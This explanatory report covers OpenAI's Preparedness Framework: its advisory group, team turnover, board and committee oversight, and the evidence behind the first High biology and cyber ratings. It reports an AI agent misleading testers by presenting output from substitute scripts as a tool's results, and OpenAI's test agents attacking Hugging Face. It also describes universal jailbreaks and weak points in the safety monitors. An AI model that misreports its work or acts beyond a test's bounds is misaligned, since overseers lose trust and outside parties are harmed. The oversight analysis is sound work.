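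Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki as arguing that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from better prediction. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. He thought this urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and progress might then outpace work on monitoring and safety.

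Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't reflect the gains from reasoning at length before answering, which can be large. Since OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 below its smaller reasoning models, a limit based on perplexity alone might have stopped the wrong model. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

Developers also use different training data and test sets, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still called perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures the field needs. He quoted a commenter from METR who doubted it was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but preferred it to computing power, because much of the speed-up from automating AI research seems to come from using computing power more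 efficiently.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November. According to Mint, they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people that could be raised as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wanted common standards to allow progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

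Whereas the marginal-risk clause may let a careful company move some way towards a careless one, the proposal would require the careless company to become more careful. That requirement would have to be enforced, and Infocom, a Greek technology publication, noted that OpenAI had left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI also accepted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", so the meaning of "sufficient" could remain as contested between companies as it is within OpenAI's framework.

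OpenAI gave its own pause in training its most capable models as an example of the problem. Infocom reported that OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI would need to know this before it could use the marginal-risk clause. Published perplexity scores don't yet provide that information because they measure ability, not safeguards, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

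## Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, and who runs the Preparedness team?

Two groups of OpenAI employees have done most of the work under the framework. The Preparedness team, announced in October 2023, built and ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and advises the chief executive. OpenAI doesn't name the SAG's members or its chair in either version of the framework. The Preparedness team's leaders are better known, partly because they have changed often. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but OpenAI denies this.

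### One decision, from report to release

Suppose OpenAI wants to release Model M, the invented model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. Staff base their tests on a threat model, an account of how such a model could lead to mass harm. The SAG has already approved this threat model. Staff send the group a Capabilities Report, it concludes that M is High for biology, and they then send a Safeguards Report.

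Before judging that report, the group can ask an outside expert, such as a virologist, for an independent opinion. The expert has no vote, and it isn't clear that the members have one either. Version 2 sets no size, quorum or voting rule for the group. It says only that the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If seven of nine members thought M's monitors were too slow and the chair disagreed, the group could still recommend release.

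The recommendation and the group's reasons then go to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release M and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. It doesn't promise to record dissent, so the chief executive might never learn that seven people had objected. The board can review and reverse the release decision.

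Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may limit what it shares if the information is highly sensitive.

The Beta includes a worked example in which the Preparedness team's monthly report raises a newly trained model's persuasion risk to High. The SAG's chair accepts the evidence, which stops the release and triggers tighter security against thieves, probably including foreign disinformation groups. The team consults other departments and proposes mitigations, and the group agrees. The chair takes the plan to the leadership, which also agrees, and the board doesn't overrule the decision. Everyone also agrees in the Beta's other example, a forecast of Critical cyber risk. Version 2 includes no such examples, so OpenAI has never illustrated what should happen when the group and the leadership disagree.

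### What the group can decide

The SAG settles ambiguous cases, orders deep dives and approves the threat models on its own authority. Approving the threat models matters because staff will probably not test for a danger missing from them. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations on them, so it should review the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

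The Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases. OpenAI wrote in both versions of the framework that its leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by prolonging debate.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. If a deployed model turned out to be dangerous, the chief executive shouldn't have to wait for a meeting before withdrawing it. One person is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer, so the chief executive could also use it to release a model before the group had finished its review.

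If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently while the group's chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This emergency procedure keeps the group involved when time is short, which weakens the argument that the leadership needs to be able to act without the SAG.

Skipping the group would also be awkward under version 2, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The two provisions are consistent only if the leadership does not have to wait for the review.

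### Appointments, then and now

| Rule | 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members and the chair | OpenAI Leadership, in consultation with the board | OpenAI Leadership |
| Members' terms | One year, with reappointment possible | One year, with reappointment possible |
| Chair | Rotates, and makes the group's final decisions | Same |
| Regular evidence | Monthly report from the Preparedness team to the SAG, the leadership and the board | Reports on each covered deployment, with no set schedule |
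| Who can request the fast track | The Preparedness team | OpenAI ("we"), with no team specified |
| What employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits |
| Deciding without the group | Allowed | Allowed |

Version 2 of the framework removed the board's role in appointments in 2025. In the Beta, OpenAI had said that consulting the board was common for important roles in general. The governance entry in version 2's change log doesn't mention the removal. The loss is modest, since the leadership always had the final choice, but consultation would have told the directors who was on the group and given them a chance to object to a member with an obvious conflict of interest.

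One-year terms have a similar drawback. OpenAI wants fresh perspectives in the group and allows reappointment to preserve experience. But the person who decides on reappointment is the person whose releases the group reviews, or that person's boss. A member who often recommends delay could be dropped at the end of the year without explanation. The chief executive could also reassign almost any employee at any time, so longer terms would help only if OpenAI protected members in other ways. Version 2 has no such protection, and it doesn't exclude executives responsible for products or revenue from the group.

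### What is known about the members

In version 2, OpenAI described the SAG as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", which suggests senior people with other jobs who probably serve part-time. In its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI said the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. It named no members there or in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, so outsiders can't use these documents to check how often the chair has rotated or whether members have expertise in biology or security.

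In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SAG, the board's Safety and Security Committee and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". This shows that people who had worked on safety at the company regarded the SAG as more than a formality, but they didn't describe how it works or who is on it.

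The group declined to lower o3-mini's levels to reflect the model's refusals, which is some evidence that it affects ratings. But that decision didn't prevent a release, because OpenAI could release a model rated Medium. A recommendation that delayed a valuable product would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. It doesn't say whether the SAG or the leadership proposed this. The framework also says that OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" recommendations from the SAG and outside experts.

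Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the leadership had ever overruled the group. In version 2, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations and its reasoning for a major deployment, but not the group's recommendation. If the chief executive released a model against the group's advice, the system card could give the chief executive's reasons and leave out the advice. OpenAI does promise to disclose context "decisive in the decision to deploy", which could be read to include the disagreement, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. The absence of a public dispute is therefore weak evidence that the leadership and the group have always agreed.

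Employees are better placed, because the summary they can request includes the recommendation. This check works only if they are willing to ask for the summary and to object when something looks wrong. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three were in a dispute with the company, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. If they are right that staff are afraid to speak, being able to request a summary is a weaker check than it appears.

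### The team's leaders

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, was the Preparedness team's first head. DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions*, from December 2023, described his team as one of three groups overseeing AI safety at OpenAI. The team was to rate unreleased models and pass its findings to the SAG. In the Beta, OpenAI also made it responsible for forecasting risks, watching for dangers the framework did not yet list and proposing changes to the risk levels.

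OpenAI moved Madry to other work in 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025, when version 2 came out, The Decoder was identifying Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager, as head of preparedness. The arrangement may have been temporary, since OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company together. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from advanced AI and wrote that there was little time to prepare. In May, OpenAI listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately among the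 people who could propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI reorganised again that summer. On 11 July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head. The Italian news agency Adnkronos identified that person as Heidecke in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

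### Whether the team still exists

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned public share sale.

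A day later Constantin added OpenAI's reply and acknowledged that she should have asked for it before publishing. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian news site ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

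Both sides describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether specialists spread across other teams still make up a team, which is partly a matter of definition. OpenAI didn't mention a current Head of Preparedness in its statement. According to Adnkronos, Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves. He may be the lead for that category, but OpenAI named only Jain.

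Even if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI hasn't broken its current framework. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to ensure there was "a dedicated team 'on the ground'" for this work, but it had dropped that commitment more than a year before the reorganisation. Version 2 doesn't mention a Preparedness team. It makes the SAG responsible for overseeing the framework, in partnership with the head of the safety organisation, and refers to the people who develop the tests only as "our team".

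### Did the turnover weaken the work?

The Preparedness team had at least four heads in less than three years, if The Decoder was right about Heidecke. Scandinaro led it for less than six months. A new head needs time to learn why colleagues chose a particular test or pass mark, and the SAG may have lost some of the same knowledge through its yearly terms. OpenAI also closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within about two years, according to Adnkronos. The Beta had named Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, among the teams that would help Preparedness put together its mitigations.

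Some of the evidence people cite for this argument is weaker. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's ethics chief and chief futurist had left along with Heidecke, but it also listed departures among commercial leaders, including the chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. High turnover across the company doesn't show that OpenAI was singling out safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That allegation is about the whole company, and the article doesn't link it to the reorganisation of this team.

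OpenAI's account of a distributed structure has some merit. A cybersecurity expert who works beside the people building cyber models may hear about a new ability sooner than a central team would. The structure also makes clear whom to ask about each of the framework's three Tracked Categories. Having a central team did not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face while the Preparedness team still existed.

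OpenAI also continued testing after July and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. That rating, which required stronger safeguards, is some evidence that the reorganisation did not badly damage the cyber work. But it shows little about the new structure, because it came so soon after the change that much of the work must have begun earlier. For example, the five self-improvement tests in the Astra system card date from GPT-5.6 Sol. ETV Bharat's dates put the release of GPT-5.6 in mid-July, about two weeks before the reported disbanding.

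A more serious problem is that some dangers don't belong to any one category. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, raised questions about autonomy and misalignment as well as cybersecurity. OpenAI's statement to the press listed leads for the three Tracked Categories but none for sandbagging, undermining safeguards or long-range autonomy, which are Research Categories. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain is responsible for all three leads, but she also runs the rest of the safety organisation. Under version 2, the SAG is the only group required to weigh every Tracked Category together for a given release. Splitting the work among several leads therefore makes OpenAI more dependent on the SAG, whose members it doesn't name.

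People outside the three categories worked on these problems. According to their letter, Korbak and Balesni studied whether monitors can still follow a model's reasoning and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, while Wang helped lead the safety cases programme. OpenAI had dismissed all three by October. Any harm to its work on misalignment may therefore come more from these dismissals than from the July reorganisation.

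In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, ITPro reported. These organizations, which evaluate AI models or study how they work, will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. METR, for instance, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). All four will work mainly on misalignment, which helps to fill the gap between the three categories. Under version 2, however, outside evaluators only supply evidence, and the SAG and the leadership decide how much weight to give it.

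## What can OpenAI's board do about these decisions?

Since 2023, OpenAI's board has had the power to reverse any decision the chief executive makes under the Preparedness Framework. One of its committees, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can also hold a model back until the company deals with a safety problem. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep that authority. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, but OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved.

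### The board in the two versions

Under both versions of the framework, the board can reverse the leadership's decisions and order the company to take a different course. The weaker-sounding phrase "given visibility into processes" also dates from 2023. In version 2, OpenAI gives that visibility to the SSC instead of the full board, but leaves the power to reverse decisions with the board.

The larger change is in how directors get information. In the Beta, OpenAI promised that the board would receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". The directors would get the Preparedness team's monthly report and a copy of every case the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sent to the leadership. They could also ask for an independent audit of the test results. Version 2 includes none of these promises. The SSC can review decisions and require information from the leadership, but it has to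 know what to ask for.

Suppose the SAG advises against releasing Model M, the hypothetical model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and the chief executive decides to release it anyway. Under the Beta, the directors would already have the SAG's argument against release and could compare it with the decision. Under version 2, they might learn of the disagreement only if the leadership mentioned it or a director asked for the SAG's recommendation.

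*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review of the Beta, welcomed the board's power to reverse decisions because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. The board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023, a month before the Beta came out, and he returned within days. The review also asked how directors would stay informed and whether the power would work in practice. OpenAI made the first question harder to answer by cutting the automatic reports.

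### How the committee came about

The board created the SSC in May 2024 and made Altman a member, so he was helping to oversee decisions that the framework assigned to him. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes.

OpenAI published the results on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The SSC became an independent oversight committee of the board, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

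The company's leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on current and future models, including how they behaved after release. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had addressed their concerns. These briefings partly make up for what OpenAI later dropped from the framework, but OpenAI announced them in a blog post and they cover only "major" releases.

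OpenAI accepted a recommendation for an integrated safety framework, with clear criteria for launching models, that the SSC would approve. Version 2 came out seven months later and gives the committee no role in approving changes to it. OpenAI may have had a different document in mind in 2024, or the SSC may have approved version 2 without the company saying so.

Version 2 also leaves out the committee's own power to delay a release, which OpenAI had described two months earlier in its report on its voluntary commitments. Anyone who reads only the framework would therefore underestimate what the committee can do.

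### The new structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general pressed the company to change the plan.

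Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its shareholders but has a public purpose written into its charter. The foundation held 26% of the company at the time, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

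The SSC belongs to the foundation. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), which largely matches Delaware's conditions, sets out how the committee relates to the company:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
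- The SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, "even" where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The company must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors.
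- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the foundation's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority.

The last condition sets no notice period. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to certain other changes, such as a new mission or owner for the company, or weaker Class N rights. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

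### What the agreements add to the framework

Under version 2, the board can reverse a decision on Model M. Under the agreements, the committee can stop the release itself, even if M is below High in every category and the framework would require no special safeguards.

The committee can also look at risks that the framework leaves out. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quoted Kolter as saying that the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including effects on users' mental health. If so, the committee could hold back a model for being too good at manipulating people, even though OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025.

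An approval right could be stronger than a power to halt, which is useful only if the committee acts in time. If a release needs the committee's approval, the company has to wait for it. The contract isn't public, so it's unclear which actions need approval or how OpenAI defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain calls on the company to publish that language, along with the foundation board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which originally set out the committee's powers.

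The rule about the mission is unusual, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns. The rule appears to exclude even the argument that a delay would reduce the value of the foundation's own stake and leave it with less money for charity. But directors who consider only the mission can still disagree about what it requires. One might vote to delay a model because it could help terrorists, while another might vote to release it because delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

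The committee's powers before a release are less clear. The agreements mention halting releases but not halting training. However, they give the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and let it require safety measures. This could reasonably be read as letting it insist on better monitoring of an internal test, or on a pause until the monitoring was ready. Such powers matter for models at the Critical level because version 2 requires safeguards for them during development.

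OpenAI hasn't updated the framework to reflect any of this. Not For Private Gain pointed out that version 2 still refers to a single board and doesn't mention the committee's power to require safety measures. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 would be an obvious place to add it.

### Known uses of the power

The committee's first publicly known model review was of o1, in September 2024. It examined the launch criteria and the safety evaluation results, and the release went ahead. In his interview with O'Brien in November 2025, Kolter said the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

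Kolter testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

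Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has any effect. His reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely examines models before release, which version 2 of the framework doesn't require. But he was describing his own committee, and there is no public information on how long the delays lasted or what the company changed. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence than a two-month wait for better safeguards.

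The leadership's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything very demanding. There is no public case of the full board reversing a leadership decision under the framework. This doesn't necessarily mean the board's oversight is weak, since the leadership may fix problems early if it expects the committee to object.

Kolter's two cases can't include the slowdowns of August 2026, because he testified three months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the first slowdown as OpenAI's own decision, which the framework required. It reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay but didn't mention the SSC. That month OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some training (Fortune, 2026), and it later withheld a successor to Astra. The committee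 may have approved or even asked for these steps, but OpenAI hasn't credited it with any of them.

### Overlapping directors

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control of the business "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, at least on the timing of releases. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticized the new structure but called it a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, mainly because of the rule about the mission.

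In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If those nine wanted to release a model as company directors, they would be unlikely to overrule themselves as foundation directors. Altman is one of the nine, so he would take part in any full-board review of his own decisions.

The overlap may help with oversight, because directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans earlier, and a wholly separate board might know too little to ask good questions. The agreements also require directors who serve on both boards to put the mission first on safety in both roles. These directors must take yearly training in their duties to each, although the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

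Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the SSC, so these ties are a bigger problem for the full board than for the committee. A delayed model could affect D'Angelo's business because Poe, the chatbot platform run by his company Quora, is a major OpenAI customer.

The committee became more independent on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined it and the foundation's board. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He appears to be the second director to serve only on the foundation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. If the other members have stayed, three of the committee's five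 members still sit on both boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director who merely wanted to please management would be unlikely to write this on the day he joined. But one new member can't decide a vote. Christiano also urged people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

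### Dependence on management

Even a fully independent committee can act only on what it knows. In the Musk trial, Courthouse News reported, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Answering a hypothetical question, a governance expert called by Musk's side said no board could accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, so the allegation is not an established fact. But it illustrates the risk for directors who rely on the chief executive to tell them when a model needs review.

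The Hugging Face break-in is a better-documented example, and it didn't require anyone to mislead the board. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own cybersecurity tests, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain, which set out this sequence, didn't know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The committee couldn't have learned about the attack from its briefings during the week when management didn't know. Its power to halt releases wouldn't have helped either, because the models were still in testing. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

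The SSC could look for such problems itself if it had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

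The foundation could change this without new powers. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this provision to have a few engineers check the company's incident logs and rerun important tests. It's unclear whether the committee has tried.

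The outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* began work inside the company in November 2026. If they can report directly to the committee, they could also give it evidence unfiltered by management.

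## Which models were first rated High, and on what evidence?

OpenAI published its first High rating on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High for biology and chemistry. This was three months after version 2 of the framework. The first High rating for cybersecurity came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Both times, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

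### The notice of June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) repeated the company's February forecast that its models would soon reach High. OpenAI executives told reporters the same and said the company was testing such models more heavily, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

The post also outlined the planned protections publicly for the first time. Models would refuse openly harmful requests. On "dual-use" topics such as virology, which serve both medicine and weapons, they would explain the science but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI had already used early versions of its monitoring on o3, a reasoning model it rated below High, partly to fix problems in its human review process before it needed the protections. The board's Safety and Security Committee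 had reviewed the approach.

OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on assumptions about how someone would build a biological weapon, and that these were hard to test. But it didn't want to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combines the web research of deep research with Operator's ability to use a browser, and it can also run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company tested a version without safety training on much the same biology questions it had used for earlier models:

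| Test | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a weapon | 20% | Above it at every stage |
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | 40%, the human average | Above it, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 faulty laboratory procedures | 42% for the median scientist, 54% for scientists' consensus | The best score of any model, but below both |
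| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a scientist at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | Above the first, below the second |

These results don't clearly separate ChatGPT agent from o3, which also scored above 20% on every stage of the long-form questions. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, likewise found the two similar on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests.

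OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that, although each improvement since had looked minor, several together could bring a model to High. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might never notice that this had happened.

Eight outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, judged the agent about as good as o3 on most tasks but better where it could search and combine many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists on the team found that it could provide background, experimental design and practical help in response to a single request. When it couldn't run a biological design tool, it misled them by writing substitute scripts and presenting their output as the tool's. Partway through the testing, the agent began answering after only a few seconds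 of reasoning. This lowered some of its scores, so they probably understate what it could do.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to use the unprotected version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, because they already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

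The experts' view matters because version 2 defines High by how much a model helps novices. On this evidence, the agent was a strong assistant for people who already had some training, but nobody had measured how much it helped beginners in a laboratory.

### GPT-5

Three weeks later OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, but for a different reason. The company wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the model "remains on the cusp" of High. It was treating the model as High mainly to prepare for future updates that might go further.

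For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a harder test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had personally used, changed any that came from publications, and invented three realistic errors for each, so the answers aren't on the internet. Twelve other scientists took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-5 scored higher than any earlier model, but only one percentage point above o3.

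SecureBio's results tell a similar story:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

Both models far outscored the experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. But GPT-5 was no better than o3 overall. If such scores meant that OpenAI couldn't treat GPT-5 as safely below High, it is hard to see why it rated o3 below High in April. OpenAI could reply that o3 already had early versions of the safeguards, and that a cautious company has to start using the High rating at some point. Still, the date of the first High rating seems to have depended as much on how prepared OpenAI was as on any jump in its models' abilities.

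### The safeguards and their measured strength

ChatGPT agent was the first model for which OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards, which AI Lab Watch called "load-bearing". The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the model as High, then concluded from an internal Safeguards Report that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI published a summary in the system card.

The report starts from a threat model built with outside biologists. They worked through how an attacker might obtain, modify and spread a known respiratory virus, and concluded that the attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI planned for attacks by novices, as the definition of High requires, and also by experts working with known agents, though the definition leaves out such experts.

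The safeguards have four main layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse weapons requests and to give only general answers about risky dual-use biology. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology and passes anything it finds to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police. A trusted-access programme would give vetted laboratories a less restricted version of the model that still refuses to help with weapons.

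OpenAI published test results for the safety training, the classifier and the reasoning monitor. It tested the classifier on a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, and the other two on deliberately difficult material:

| Layer of ChatGPT agent's safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety training, on prompts by biologists trying to break it | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Safety training, on hard prompts resembling real use | 96.9% of answers safe |
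| Biology classifier | Caught 96% of biology content; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
| Reasoning monitor, on past jailbreaks and borderline cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous |

The model gave an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the biologists' prompts. If the classifier flagged 96% of those answers and the monitor caught 83.8% of the flagged ones, the two would stop about 80%. By this rough calculation, between 2% and 3% of the prompts would still get a dangerous answer through. The real figure could be lower, since OpenAI filled the monitor's test set with cases that an earlier version had missed, or higher, because prompts disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the monitor too.

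The most serious weakness was the universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many different dangerous questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute had seen the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's private policy text, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

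Testers put more work into GPT-5, and found less:

- Nineteen people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking it through the API, the interface that developers use. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific, usable information. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked those three.
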